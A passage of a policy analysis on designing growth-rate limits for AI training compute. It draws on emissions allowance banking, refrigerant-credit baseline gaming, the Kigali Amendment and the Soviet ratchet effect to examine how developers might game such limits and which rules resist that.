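Whether a developer would choose to wait is less certain. Saving allowances is worthwhile when they become scarcer, as they did for sulphur dioxide in 2000. A compute allowance that rises by 50% a year could also become scarcer relative to demand, because frontier training compute has been growing much faster than that. If developers wanted to keep up anything like this pace, each year's allowance would cover a smaller share of the compute they wanted. Better algorithms are another reason to wait, since Epoch AI estimates that an operation saved until next year would achieve as much as three today.

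Competition discourages saving, because a developer that stays at 100 units while its rivals use 225 may lose its customers. The companies most likely to save are those that are already behind or don't have enough chips to use their whole allowance. A company could also save allowances while it uses most of its chips to serve customers, then switch the chips to training. A saved allowance costs nothing to store and, unlike a chip, doesn't wear out.

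The developer's total over three years is 712.5 units whether it saves allowances or not. For a pollutant that builds up in the environment, the total matters more than the timing. A tonne of carbon dioxide released in 2007 does nearly the same damage as one released in 2005, so letting companies choose the year lowers their costs and does little extra harm. *Intertemporal permit trading for the control of greenhouse gas emissions* shows formally that regulators can achieve the best path of greenhouse gas emissions by setting the right total and the right exchange rate between periods.

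A growth-rate limit has a different purpose. Its supporters want time to study each generation of models before a much larger one arrives. A developer that uses its full allowance every year takes steps of 50, 75 and 112.5 units, while the developer that saves takes steps of 0, 0 and 412.5. If the danger were proportional to the square of the step (an assumption chosen only for illustration), the second path would be about eight times as dangerous as the first, although both use the same total allowance over the three years.

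Researchers can use the two quiet years to study existing models. But nobody learns anything from this developer's models at 150 or 225 units, because it never trains them. That matters less if a rival has already trained and tested a 500-unit model, because the developer is then not the first to reach that size.

Banking also gives developers a new reason to hide compute. A developer that uses 100 units of a 150-unit allowance but reports 80 adds an extra 20 units to its savings, whereas without banking it would gain nothing from the false report. If the developer did this in both years, it could use 552.5 units in year 3. Alberola and Chevallier cite experiments by Cason and Gangadharan in which banking increased both rule-breaking and total emissions when enforcement was weak. An auditor would have to check total compute even in years when the developer was well below its limit, and an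 error in year 1 could still affect how much compute the developer was allowed to use years later.

### Borrowing

If developers could borrow freely, the developer in the example could use its allowances for all three years in year 1. That would be 712.5 units, seven times its use in year 0, and it would then have to stop training for two years.

A developer that banks allowances holds back first and gets the larger model later, while one that borrows gets the model first and the regulator has to rely on its promise to train less later. A polluter can repay borrowed allowances by emitting less later, which for a long-lived gas undoes most of the harm, but training less in year 2 doesn't make the model from year 1 any less capable. Even if the regulator charged interest, such as 1.5 units for each one borrowed, the developer would still have the model throughout the repayment period.

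The developer might also never repay. It could go bankrupt and sell the weights, or move its training to another country. It could also ask for relief, and would probably have a good chance of getting it, since by then it would have many customers and perhaps the best model in the industry. Governments would have to choose between enforcing the debt and keeping a national champion competitive. Economists have raised a similar concern about carbon trading. Alberola and Chevallier cite a warning from Grubb and Neuhoff that companies might borrow so heavily that the debt would constrain negotiations over the next period's limits.

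A rising allowance makes the debt easier to carry and extend. Suppose the developer borrows all 225 units of its year 2 allowance and uses 375 units in year 1. In year 2 it borrows the 337.5 units of year 3, and so on. If the regulator keeps allowing this, the developer never trains less than the schedule permits. It uses an extra 225 units in the first year and then stays one year ahead of everyone else.

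A ban on borrowing, as in the Acid Rain Program, avoids all this. Allowing a small overrun may still be sensible. A developer whose run needs 151 units instead of 150 shouldn't have to abandon it in December, and the regulator could deduct two units from its next allowance for each extra unit.

### Four ways to limit saving

The simplest way to limit saving is to make saved units expire, but a developer can avoid losing units by using its oldest ones first. Suppose each unit is valid for the year of issue and the following year, and the developer enters year 2 with 50 old units and 225 new ones. If it needs 100 units that year, it uses the 50 old ones and 50 new ones, and keeps 175 for year 3. To prevent this, the regulator must require developers to use new units first. The developer then uses 100 new units, the 50 old ones expire at the end of year 2, and it has 125 left for year 3.

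A discount reduces the value of saved units each year. If they lose half their value at the start of each year, the developer's 50 units become 25 in year 2. The developer saves another 125 that year, and the resulting 150 become 75 in year 3. A discount could also cancel the gain from saving units until algorithms improve. If an operation does three times as much work after a year, a saved unit would have to shrink to a third, which would leave about 47 units in year 3. Modified banking does the reverse and pays savers interest. In pollution markets, early restraint is usually worth encouraging for its own sake, but a compute regulator may have to worry about how developers later use the units they saved.

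A regulator can also limit how much a developer may save. If savings may not exceed 10% of the new year's allowance, the developer can carry at most 33.75 units into year 3. The developer would probably use up anything above the limit in December, as agencies do with expiring budgets. It might also transfer units to subsidiaries or friendly start-ups, so the regulator would have to count companies under common control together and restrict trading.

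The EU has taken a less direct approach to its carbon surplus. When the surplus is large, a reserve mechanism reduces the number of new allowances that governments auction. The European Commission's memorandum puts the 2020 reduction at about 375 million allowances, nearly 35% of the auction supply. This shrinks the total over time but lets owners keep the allowances they have saved. A similar reserve for compute would reduce the new allowances available to companies that had saved nothing, while the company with a large stock could still make its jump.

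Of these measures, only a separate cap on yearly growth directly limits the jump. If a developer may never use more than 1.5 times what it used the year before, and it used 100 units in year 2, it can use at most 150 in year 3, however many it has saved.

| Rule on saved units | Most the developer may use in year 3 | Multiple of its use in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 512.5 units | 5.1 |
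| Valid for one extra year, oldest used first | 512.5 | 5.1 |
| Valid for one extra year, newest used first | 462.5 | 4.6 |
| Lose half their value each year | 412.5 | 4.1 |
| At most 10% of the new allowance | 371.25 | 3.7 |
| No saving at all | 337.5 | 3.4 |
| No restriction, but use may rise at most 50% a year | 150 | 1.5 |

With a step cap of 50%, the developer can never use its savings, because its permitted use rises at the same rate as the schedule and never catches up. A looser cap lets it use some of them. If use may double each year, for example, the developer can go from 100 units in year 2 to 200, 400 and 800 in years 3 to 5. It first draws on its savings in year 5, when the schedule allows only about 759.

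The step cap also has drawbacks. It makes a limit set by the calendar depend partly on past use, which requires yearly totals. A company that used nothing last year could never start, so small developers need an exemption. The cap also applies to a company's total use and doesn't limit the size of its largest model. A developer that used 20 of its 100 units on its largest model in year 2 could use all 150 of its units on one model in year 3.

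A regulator should include any restrictions from the start. Ellerman and Montero point out that a ban on carrying old allowances into a stricter program would lead companies to use them up in the final years of the old program. Similarly, if a regulator announced in year 2 that it would cancel saved compute at the end of the year, it would set off the burst of training it wanted to prevent.

### Why some saving is still worth allowing

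A complete ban on saving allowances penalizes developers for delaying runs, even for safety reasons. Suppose a developer plans a 60-unit run for November but finds a problem in testing and waits until February. If unused units expire, it loses those 60 units and has to use next year's allowance for the run. This gives managers another reason to start on time. A growth-rate limit shouldn't discourage choices like Anthropic's delay to the pre-training of its next model.

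Saving also lowers costs. Chips arrive late, and a developer may want to wait for better ones or for the results of a smaller experiment. If it can keep its units, it needn't use them up in December on runs of little value, and auditors have fewer hurried runs to examine. Saving might also lead developers to support the limit, since their saved units would become worthless if the government abolished it.

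Developers will save allowances only if they trust the regulator to honour them. Liebman and Mahoney, as summarised by Chicago Booth, advise that Congress commit not to divert federal agencies' saved money to other purposes or cut their later budgets in response. They concede that carrying money over weakens Congress's control and may encourage agencies to procrastinate.

For compute, a small carry-over would preserve much of this flexibility. In the table, letting the developer save up to 10% of the new allowance adds only 33.75 units to its maximum in year 3. That wouldn't cover the postponed 60-unit run, so the regulator might add an exception for runs that a developer registered in advance and then delayed for testing. The exception would need a short deadline and a ban on resale, or developers would register runs they never intended to carry out.

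## Quotas on refrigerant gases: inflated baselines and rushes before a rule starts

A regulator calculates every allowance from a baseline, which restrictions on saved allowances don't affect. If a developer's baseline is its own past use in a given year, it can raise all its later allowances by using or reporting more compute in that year. Makers of refrigerant gases have had a similar incentive since the early 2000s, because several environmental schemes used the makers' output in certain years to calculate how much they could earn or produce.

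### What a larger baseline is worth

Let B be the true baseline, g the permitted growth a year and x the fraction by which the developer inflates the baseline. The allowance in year t rises from B × (1+g)^t to B × (1+x) × (1+g)^t, so a 20% inflation raises every later allowance by 20%. The gain can also be expressed as the number of years, d, that an honest developer would have to wait for the same allowance:

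(1+g)^d = 1+x, so d = ln(1+x) / ln(1+g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A 20% inflation is worth 0.182/0.405 = 0.45 years, or about 5 months, if the limit permits 50% growth a year. If it permits only 10%, the same inflation is worth almost 2 years.

| Permitted growth a year | Baseline inflated by 20% | By 50% | By 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58.5% (0.2 orders of magnitude) | 5 months | 11 months | 18 months |
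| 50% | 5 months | 12 months | 21 months |
| 10% | 23 months | 51 months | 87 months |

In the earlier example, 20 extra units of computing in the baseline year give the developer permission to use 142.5 more units over years 1 to 3. Even if those 20 units were useless, adding them would be profitable as long as permission to use one unit was worth more than about 14% of what a unit of computing costs.

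This calculation assumes the regulator sets the baseline once. If each year's use sets the next year's limit, the incentive returns every year, as it did for Soviet factories.

The choice of baseline date can matter more than any false accounting. A developer that keeps up with the fivefold annual growth of frontier training compute uses 20% more after six weeks, so delaying the baseline date by six weeks raises its baseline as much as inflating the figure by 20%. A full year's delay raises the baseline as much as four years of growth at a permitted rate of 50% a year.

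### Credits for destroying a waste gas

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emissions limits for developed countries. Under its Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), these countries could meet part of their obligations by buying credits from projects in developing countries. Each credit represented one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, that a project had kept out of the atmosphere. To calculate the number of credits, regulators needed a baseline, which is an estimate of what emissions would have been without the project.

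Nineteen of these projects were at factories that made HCFC-22, a refrigerant and an ingredient of Teflon. Making 100 tonnes of HCFC-22 also produces 1.5 to 4 tonnes of HFC-23, a waste gas. Before the scheme, factories in developing countries released this gas into the air. The CDM counted a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

*Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential* (Wara, 2008) calculates what a factory could earn by destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. At a waste rate of 3%, each kilogram of HCFC-22 comes with 30 grams of HFC-23, equivalent to 351 kilograms of carbon dioxide. At €10 a credit, destroying that waste earned €3.51 and cost about €0.09. The kilogram of refrigerant sold for about €1.60, so the waste was worth more than twice as much as the product. Credits later peaked above €24, according to *HFC-23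 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* (Carbon Pulse, 2016).

The CDM's board saw the danger, so it excluded new factories and used each existing factory's records up to 2004 to limit the credits it could earn in a year. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) describes the usual calculation. Regulators took the factory's highest annual output of HCFC-22 in the baseline years and multiplied it by the lowest waste rate in those years, or by 3% if that was lower. A factory could therefore raise its baseline with one year of unusually high output, but not with one year of unusually high waste. The program had become public in 2003, so managers had a year or more to increase the output that would count.

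Wara reports that output at the participating factories rose by 50% during the baseline years, while analysts had predicted a 33% rise for the industry in developing countries. If output would have risen by 33% without the scheme, the baselines were about 13% too high. Wara suspects that factories able to make several gases switched to HCFC-22, but concedes that nobody can tell from public information whether they were responding to the credits or to demand.

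The prediction may have been too low. It was based on output in all developing countries combined growing by about 26,000 tonnes a year, but Munnings and colleagues cite data showing that China's output alone grew by nearly 50,000 tonnes a year from 2002 to 2010. Ordinary demand could therefore explain some or all of the difference.

The evidence that factories also inflated their waste rates in the baseline years is weaker. Wara points out that the average reported rate was 2.99%, just under the 3% cap. But Munnings and colleagues put the average for twelve of the factories at 3.2% in 2002, before their owners knew about the scheme.

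Better evidence comes from the years when factories were earning credits. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim credits for it. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, described two factories whose waste rates rose once the waste could earn credits (EIA 2010). At several others, annual output of HCFC-22 matched the amount eligible for credits.

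Munnings and colleagues estimated that the actual baselines allowed twelve factories in China and Mexico between 9% and 14% more credits than they would have received if output had grown as forecast during the baseline years. They still conclude that the projects probably did little net harm to the climate, because the baselines stayed fixed for years while the industry kept growing, and factories eventually destroyed a lot of gas without receiving credits for it. In the middle scenario, the 5,926 tonnes of unearned credit nearly equal the 5,941 tonnes of uncredited destruction. Their estimates range from a net increase of 147 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent to a net cut of 555 million.

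A fixed baseline becomes stricter as an industry outgrows it. This correction would not occur under a growth-rate limit, because the allowance would grow from the inflated baseline and the developer would keep its 20% advantage indefinitely.

### Russian factories after a rule change

Four plants at two Russian chemical sites earned credits for destroying HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), another powerful greenhouse gas. The credits came from Joint Implementation, a Kyoto scheme similar to the CDM but for countries with their own emissions limits. Two of the three projects at these sites used the CDM's safeguards at first. They dropped the safeguards in June 2011, when a credit still sold for more than €10, and backdated the change to January 2010.

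*Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) reports that waste gas jumped in the second quarter of 2011 to levels the plants had never reached before, and stayed high. The third project never had the safeguards, and its waste also rose well above past levels once the project began. Most of the increase came from more waste per tonne of product rather than higher production. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that waste SF6 at one plant rose from 2% of useful output to 16.9%.

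Kollmuss and colleagues estimate that the plants received 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66 to 79% of those issued to them for the periods without safeguards. This is much stronger evidence of gaming than the CDM baselines provide, because the same plants can be compared before and after they could profit from extra waste. Demand for the product can't explain why they suddenly generated more waste per tonne of it.

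Some monitoring reports recorded more HFC-23 burned than the plant had generated, and the auditor that checked them, Bureau Veritas Certification, didn't identify the problem. Oversight was weak throughout the UN carbon credit scheme. Host countries issued 97% of its credits without international supervision, according to Yeo (2015), *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*.

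China later dealt with HFC-23 more cheaply. Its government paid factories 4 yuan (about €0.50) per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent destroyed in 2014 and cut the rate to 1 yuan by 2019, according to IGSD (2024), an environmental policy institute. Destruction cost about €0.25 a tonne, judging by Wara's figures, so making extra waste was much less profitable under the subsidy than with a €10 credit. From 2015, China also required new HCFC-22 factories to include equipment for treating HFC-23.

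### The Kigali Amendment's baseline years

In October 2016, governments meeting in Kigali agreed to reduce HFCs, the refrigerants that were replacing HCFC-22 and similar gases. For China and many other developing countries, the baseline is their average HFC output or consumption from 2020 to 2022, plus 65% of an older baseline for HCFCs. Producers therefore knew more than three years in advance which years would set the baseline. These countries' limits began in 2024 and fall by 10% in 2029.

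China Chemical Reporter's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020) says that some Chinese producers sped up construction to have plants running in time to compete for larger quotas. It lists added capacity of 80,000 tonnes a year for the refrigerant R32, 60,000 for R125 and 30,000 for R134a. Quotas on the previous generation of refrigerants had created shortages and raised prices, so a company with a large quota could expect to profit.

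The capacity figures are evidence that producers expanded, but the explanation of their motive comes from a trade magazine. Producers may also have expected more demand as customers gave up HCFCs. Capacity doesn't count toward the baseline until a factory uses it.

The Chinese government did not freeze new capacity for five common HFCs until 1 January 2022, when two of the three baseline years were over. The freeze, ordered in a notice of 28 December 2021, began two years before the international limit, according to Inside Climate News' *China Moves to Freeze Production of Climate Super-Pollutants*. IGSD's *China Issues Policy to Control New Production Capacity for Selected HFCs* explains that the freeze exempted projects whose environmental assessments were already approved. This favored companies that had applied early.

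The resulting limit lets China legally raise its HFC consumption by up to 15%, according to VASA's *China's HFC emissions exceed 20 per cent of global total*, in which an EIA campaigner blames the way the amendment calculates baselines. Inflating output in 2020 to 2022 would create this kind of room for growth, but so would the added HCFC allowance, even if no producer had inflated its output. The available evidence shows that companies expanded and that the limit leaves room for growth, but not how much of that room the expansion created.

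If a government divides a fixed national total among companies according to their past output, a company that inflates its record takes quota from its rivals. The national limit is higher only if total output in the baseline years was higher. A growth-rate limit with a separate baseline for each AI developer has no fixed total, so each inflated record would add to the compute the rule allows.

### Chips bought before export controls

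No AI developer has yet had a growth-rate baseline to inflate. In the nearest parallel, Chinese companies bought Nvidia's AI chips before the United States tightened its export controls.

In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new restrictions. About $1 billion was for some 100,000 A800 chips due that year, and the rest was for delivery in 2024. Nvidia had designed the A800 to comply with the 2022 US export controls, and in October 2023 the US extended them to cover it. The following month, Tencent's president told investors that the company had enough chips to develop its Hunyuan model for at least a couple more generations.

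In April 2025, the US imposed a licence requirement on the H20, a later chip for China. For the quarter that ended that month, Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales before the requirement and another $2.5 billion that it could not ship. These figures show how much business can depend on the date a rule starts, though they don't separate stockpiling from ordinary demand.

Export controls restrict sales, so a chip already in a Chinese data centre remains useful. A limit on computing would also restrict the use of old chips. The equivalent rush would be to finish large training runs before the limit began, because developers would keep the weights. If those months counted toward a developer's baseline, the extra training would also increase its allowance.

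### Raising the recorded compute of a baseline year

A developer's most respectable option is to bring forward runs it had already planned. It loses some efficiency by using older algorithms, but the work is real and the records can be entirely accurate. An auditor could notice that the runs were bunched together but would have no grounds to call it cheating.

A developer could inflate its baseline fairly easily by repeating calculations. Training usually takes six operations per parameter for each token, two of which calculate the model's output. Engineers short of memory sometimes discard intermediate results and calculate them again, which raises the total to about eight. A developer that did this throughout the baseline year would record a third more operations and end up with the same model. An outsider measuring power use would see that the chips were busy but find nothing suspicious.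 An inspector with access to the code could find the repetition, and a rule that counted only the six necessary operations would make it pointless.

Useless training runs are harder to rule out. The rise in waste per tonne of product exposed the Russian plants, but AI research has no normal ratio of compute to results. A developer that uses 20 units to train a poor model can call it a failed experiment.

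Those methods require chips and electricity, but overestimating the compute used in an old run requires neither. Engineers often estimate a run's compute by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' maximum speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Recording that share as 48% instead of 40% inflates the result by 20%. Outsiders could check the number of chips against purchases and the running time against electricity bills, but they would need detailed logs to check the share. A rough outside estimate would expose a doubled baseline much more easily than one inflated by 20%.

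Inconsistent definitions can also inflate a baseline, even if every reported number is accurate. Suppose a developer counts 70 units of finished runs and 30 units of failed runs and small experiments in its baseline, then reports only finished runs in later years. Its baseline is 43% higher than if it had counted only finished runs from the start. An outsider can read a rule to see whether it permits this, but needs a company's complete records to see whether the company has done it.

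If baselines pass to the new owner, a developer could also buy another company for its baseline. At 50% growth, a failed laboratory with a baseline of 30 units would bring allowances of 45, 67.5 and about 101 units in years 1 to 3, even if its equipment is worthless. Acquisitions are usually easy to notice. A regulator could cancel the allowance of a company that has stopped training, although that would also punish the creditors of one that failed honestly. Rented chips create a related problem, because the cloud provider and its customer may both claim the same operations. The regulator can catch this only by comparing their claims.

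### Baselines that are harder to inflate

Suppose a government announces a growth-rate limit in year 0, and three developers have used the following amounts of compute up to then. The first has increased its use fivefold each year, the second has kept its use steady, and the third is a start-up.

| | Fast-growing developer | Steady developer | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use two years before the announcement | 12 units | 100 units | 0 units |
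| Use one year before | 60 | 100 | 0 |
| Use in year 0 | 300 | 100 | 20 |
| Baseline from the year before the announcement | 60 | 100 | 0 |
| Baseline from the three-year average | 124 | 100 | 6.7 |
| Common baseline, year 0 total divided by three | 140 | 140 | 140 |

Munnings and colleagues consider it simplest to announce a scheme only once companies can no longer change the behaviour that sets their baselines. A regulator can do this by basing them on a year that is already over. In the example, the developers' actions in year 0 then don't affect their baselines. But the fast-growing developer, which used 300 units, is allowed only 90 in year 1, while the steady one is allowed to grow to 150 and the start-up is not allowed to train at all.

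For a real AI limit, a cautious regulator would choose a baseline year of 2025 or earlier, because developers could have begun to prepare when the public argument over pacing started in July 2026. The regulator would then depend on estimates of old runs, which developers could exaggerate unless they had kept records good enough to prove past use.

An early baseline also doesn't remove the reason to train before the limit starts. The regulator could reduce a developer's first allowance by any extra computing it did after the announcement. A developer due 150 units that had rushed through an extra 60 would then start with 90. Companies would object, with some justification, that the runs were legal at the time.

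Averaging several years works well only for companies that grow slowly. If the steady developer inflates its year 0 use by 20%, its three-year average rises by less than 7%. The same inflation raises the fast-growing developer's average by 16%, because year 0 makes up most of its three-year total. Averaging also gives that developer a baseline far below its current use. And if the regulator names all the years in advance, as the Kigali Amendment did, a company can inflate every one of them.

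A regulator could estimate each developer's baseline independently, perhaps by counting its chips and assuming that each one achieved 40% of its maximum speed. The estimate would be too low for developers whose engineers did better and too high for those with idle chips. A company that rented chips from another company might receive no baseline if the estimate counted those chips as the owner's. The CDM's board faced the same kind of dispute over waste rates. The chemical company DuPont had achieved 1.3% at its factory and wanted that as the standard, but factories in developing countries said they couldn't match it. The board settled on the 3% cap when it had data from only two factories.

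A common baseline gives each company less reason to inflate its record because all of them share the gain. If the fast-growing developer adds 60 units to its record in year 0, each company's baseline rises by only 20, and two-thirds of the benefit goes to its competitors. Setting the baseline at a number unrelated to recent use would remove even the developer's own share. A common baseline is hardest on the largest developer, which would have to cut its computing by 30% in year 1, while the start-up could increase its own more than tenfold. A developer could also create two new subsidiaries and claim two more baselines of 140 units, unless the regulator treated the whole group as one company.

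## Soviet production targets: when this year's use sets next year's limit

If each year's compute sets the next year's limit, every year is a baseline year. Soviet factory managers worked under a rule like this for decades. A manager earned a bonus for meeting the annual output target, which planners set at the factory's past output plus an allowance for expected productivity gains. Linz's *Ratchet Effect* puts the bonus at 40 to 60% of a manager's monthly salary. Beating the target earned a larger bonus but also brought a higher target the next year, without a matching increase in materials.

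Managers therefore avoided beating their targets even when they could. Economists call this the ratchet effect, in which people change what they do in one period because the result sets their target or limit for the next. According to Linz, managers saved materials for later, traded them unofficially with other factories, or hid extra output from the planners. They also ordered more materials than they needed and kept asking for investment in new capacity. The economist Joseph Berliner, who interviewed Soviet emigrants about factory life in the 1930s and 1940s, described similar hoarding of capacity, labour and stocks.

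Soviet managers held output back to keep the next year's target low. A growth-rate limit based on past use gives AI developers the opposite incentive, to use compute they don't need so that next year's allowance is higher.

### What an extra unit was worth to a manager

Weitzman (1976), in *The new Soviet incentive model*, distinguishes two problems. Before planners set a target, managers had a reason to understate what they could produce. Once the target was set, they had a reason to hold back output so that next year's target would be lower. He returned to the second problem in *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives* (1980).

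The trade-off is easy to write down in a simple form. Suppose a manager earns b for each unit above the target, and the planner raises the next target by a fraction a of the amount by which output beat this one. An extra unit earns b now. It also raises next year's target by a, which costs the manager ab, and the effect on each later target is 1 − a times the effect on the one before. Adding up these losses at an interest rate r leaves

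net reward for an extra unit = b × r/(r + a)

The first small amount of ratcheting causes most of the loss in the manager's bonus. With an interest rate of 10%, the manager keeps the whole bonus if a is 0, half if a is 10%, a sixth if a is 50%, and an eleventh if a is 100%.

Evidence from a Chilean drinks company fits this pattern. In *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025) studied the company's salespeople. Just over half of their pay depended on reaching sales goals. Until August 2016, supervisors in about half of the sales units set the goals themselves, and some raised them much more than others after a good month. The company then switched everyone to a single formula, so some salespeople faced more ratcheting than before and others less.

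Reducing ratcheting by one standard deviation, roughly the typical difference between supervisors, raised sales by 19% on average. Going from no ratcheting to some had twice the effect of going from an average level to a high one. Bojilov and colleagues also describe experiments in which tree planters worked about 20% less hard when told that their current output could affect their future pay rate.

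Other evidence is less favorable to the theory. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2024) used nine annual surveys of senior managers and found that companies did raise targets after good results. But the managers considered the new targets easier to reach, which suggests they had little reason to hold back. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found in laboratory experiments that competition in the labor market nearly eliminated the effect.

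Competition among AI developers wouldn't help in the same way. A worker can leave an employer who raises the target, but rival developers in one country all have the same regulator. Competition also makes next year's compute more valuable, which strengthens the incentive to waste compute this year.

### Burning compute to earn a higher limit

Suppose the developer in the earlier example has an allowance of 150 units in year 1 but needs only 120. If each year's limit is 1.5 times the developer's use in the previous year, using 120 units gives it an allowance of 180 in year 2. If it wastes another 30 units, it gets 225. Each wasted unit adds 1.5 units to the next allowance.

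Let c be the cost of running one useless unit, and let v be the value next year of permission to use one more unit, after paying for the computing itself. With permitted growth g and interest rate r, waste pays if

c < v × (1+g)/(1+r)

At 50% growth and 10% interest, this means v must be more than 73% of c. If the developer doesn't expect to reach next year's limit, v is zero and it has no reason to waste anything to raise that limit.

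Waste is more attractive if the limit will restrict the developer for several years, because a higher allowance next year lets it use more that year, which raises the following year's allowance too. If the extra permission is equally valuable in each of the next three years, v needs to be only about 17% of c for waste to be worthwhile. If the limit permits 10% growth, v needs to be 33% of c, because each wasted unit brings a smaller reward when permitted growth is slower. But permission would probably also be scarcer and more valuable under such a limit.

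The cost c depends on why the developer is below its limit. If it has idle chips, a wasted unit of compute costs little more than the electricity. If it would have to turn customers away, it also loses their payments. If it is below its limit because it lacks chips, it can't waste compute unless it rents some. Wasting the compute on experiments with a small chance of success lowers the net cost and, as with an inflated baseline, makes the waste very hard to prove.

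Waste also allows the sudden jumps that the limit is meant to prevent. Suppose the developer needs only 120 units in each of years 1 and 2 but uses its full allowance both times. It wastes 30 units in year 1 and 105 in year 2, and may then use 337.5 in year 3. If all of that goes to useful training, its useful compute rises by 181% in one year, while its recorded compute rises by only 50% a year. Without the waste, its allowance in year 3 would be 180 units.

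If wasting computing costs little enough, every developer with enough chips fills its allowance, and the totals are the same as under a calendar schedule. The same jumps are then possible, and more electricity is used. To prevent this, auditors would have to judge which computing was useful, which is much harder than adding it up.

A limit based on past use also penalizes caution, and for longer than expiring allowances do. Suppose the developer that postpones a 60-unit run because of a problem in testing had planned to use all 150 units in year 1. It uses only 90, so its allowance in year 2 is 135 units instead of 225, although it now has an additional run to do. Even if it uses its full allowance from then on, every later allowance is 40% lower than it would have been. The developer could avoid this by running filler work on the chips while it investigates the problem.

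### Letting the allowance grow from the last allowance

A regulator can remove the incentive to waste by calculating each allowance from the previous allowance instead of from use. This amounts to a calendar schedule for one developer. Postponing a run then no longer reduces later allowances.

However, like any calendar schedule, it lets a developer that has held back increase its use sharply later, even without banked allowances. If the developer stays at 120 units through year 5, it can use about 1,139 in year 6, or 9.5 times as much.

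No formula avoids both faults completely. Suppose a regulator wants a developer that uses all 150 of its units to get 225 next year, and also wants no developer to grow by more than 50%. A developer that uses only 120 can then get at most 180, so under any formula it would gain at least 45 units next year by wasting another 30 this year. The regulator can shrink that reward only by letting a developer that uses 120 grow by more than 50%, or by giving less than 225 to one that uses 150.

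The table compares several mixtures for a developer that used 100 units in year 0 and may use 150 in year 1. The last column shows how much a developer could increase its use after a year of much lower use.

| Rule for the year 2 allowance | Allowance after using 120 units | Extra allowance for wasting the other 30 | Allowance after using only 60 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times year 1 use | 180 | 45 | 90 |
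| 1.5 times the year 1 allowance | 225 | 0 | 225 |
| 1.5 times the midpoint between use and allowance | 202.5 | 22.5 | 157.5 |
| 1.5 times average use in years 0 and 1 | 165 | 22.5 | 120 |
| 1.5 times year 1 use, but at least the year 1 allowance | 180 | 45 | 150 |
| 1.5 times the year 1 allowance, but at most twice year 1 use | 225 | 0 | 120 |

The midpoint rule gives half credit for unused allowance, which halves the reward for waste. Waste is now worthwhile only if v is at least 147% of c when the benefit lasts one year, or 35% when it lasts three. This could stop waste where permission isn't very valuable. But a developer that used 60 units could still grow to 157.5, more than two and a half times its use.

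Averaging delays half of the reward for waste but doesn't remove it, because the wasted units count again toward the year 3 allowance. It also makes the limit stricter than its stated rate. A developer that always uses its full allowance can grow by only about 32% a year in the long run, because the average includes an older and smaller year. A regulator that wanted to allow 50% growth would have to use a larger multiplier, which would increase the reward for waste again.

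The Chilean company's formula was also an average. It gave weights of 25%, 15% and 10% to sales in the previous three months and 50% to sales in the same month a year earlier. The weights add up to 100%, so each extra sale raised later goals by one unit in total. Bojilov and colleagues found that salespeople still slowed down as they approached their goals. Daily sales were 11.8% lower when someone had reached 90 to 100% of the monthly goal than when they were below 80%, and 27% lower above 120%. Bonuses stopped rising at 125% of the goal, which may explain part of the slowdown above 120%.

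A floor that prevents the allowance from falling protects developers that pause. In the table, a developer that used 60 units still has an allowance of 150 the next year, as would one that used none. But a floor doesn't reduce waste by a developer that needs 120 units, because its allowance is already rising.

The last of the six rules looks the most promising. It adds a step cap, like the one considered for saved allowances, so a developer can at most double its use in a year. A developer that uses at least three-quarters of its allowance gains nothing from waste. Below that level, the incentive to waste returns and is stronger, because each wasted unit adds two units to the next allowance. For example, a developer that uses 120 of its 225 units in year 2 may use 240 in year 3, but wasting another 48.75 units in year 2 would raise that limit to 337.5.

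This rule works only if the regulator can tolerate an occasional doubling. If the regulator believes that any rise above 50% is dangerous, it has to accept the full incentive to waste computing, and it has to check what the computing was for.

If the limit is tied to the industry frontier, only the largest company can raise it by wasting compute. If that company used 300 units, it could waste another 30 to raise its own allowance from 450 to 495, but its rivals' allowances would rise by the same amount. It would probably do this only if it had far more chips than they did.

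### When fast progress brings a tighter limit

A regulator that learns from experience may create a second ratchet. Suppose it reviews the permitted growth rate every January, and a developer used 150 units in year 1. At 50% growth, the developer may use 225 units in year 2 and 337.5 in year 3. If the developer announces an impressive result in December and the regulator responds by cutting the rate to 20%, those limits fall to 180 and 216. The developer could keep the higher allowance for at least another year by announcing the result in February instead.

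Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, analyse this kind of concealment. In their model, a planner doesn't know whether a firm is highly productive. The planner offers terms for the first year, observes the firm's output, and offers new terms for the second. If a productive firm reveals itself, the planner sets the second year's terms so that the firm earns no surplus. The firm can instead imitate a less productive one, giving up some profit in the first year to keep a surplus in the second.

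For example, if imitation would cost the firm 3 this year and preserve a surplus of 5 next year, worth 4.5 today, the firm hides its productivity. If imitation cost much more than the later surplus was worth, the firm would reveal its productivity. Between these cases, the firm in the model sometimes hides, so the planner can't draw a definite conclusion from low output. Laffont and Tirole (1985), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, reach a more pessimistic result in a related model, where no first-year terms can make agents fully reveal their different abilities.

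An AI developer could imitate a less productive firm by delaying a release, publishing weaker test scores or using a new model only internally. It would lose revenue and publicity. A company with strong competitors might find that loss too great, while one whose new model is mainly useful for its own research might lose very little.

A limit that combined both ratchets would encourage a developer to report a lot of compute and few results. Soviet managers similarly ordered more materials than they needed and hid finished goods. A regulator that accepted such reports would underestimate how much progress compute produces, and might loosen the limit.

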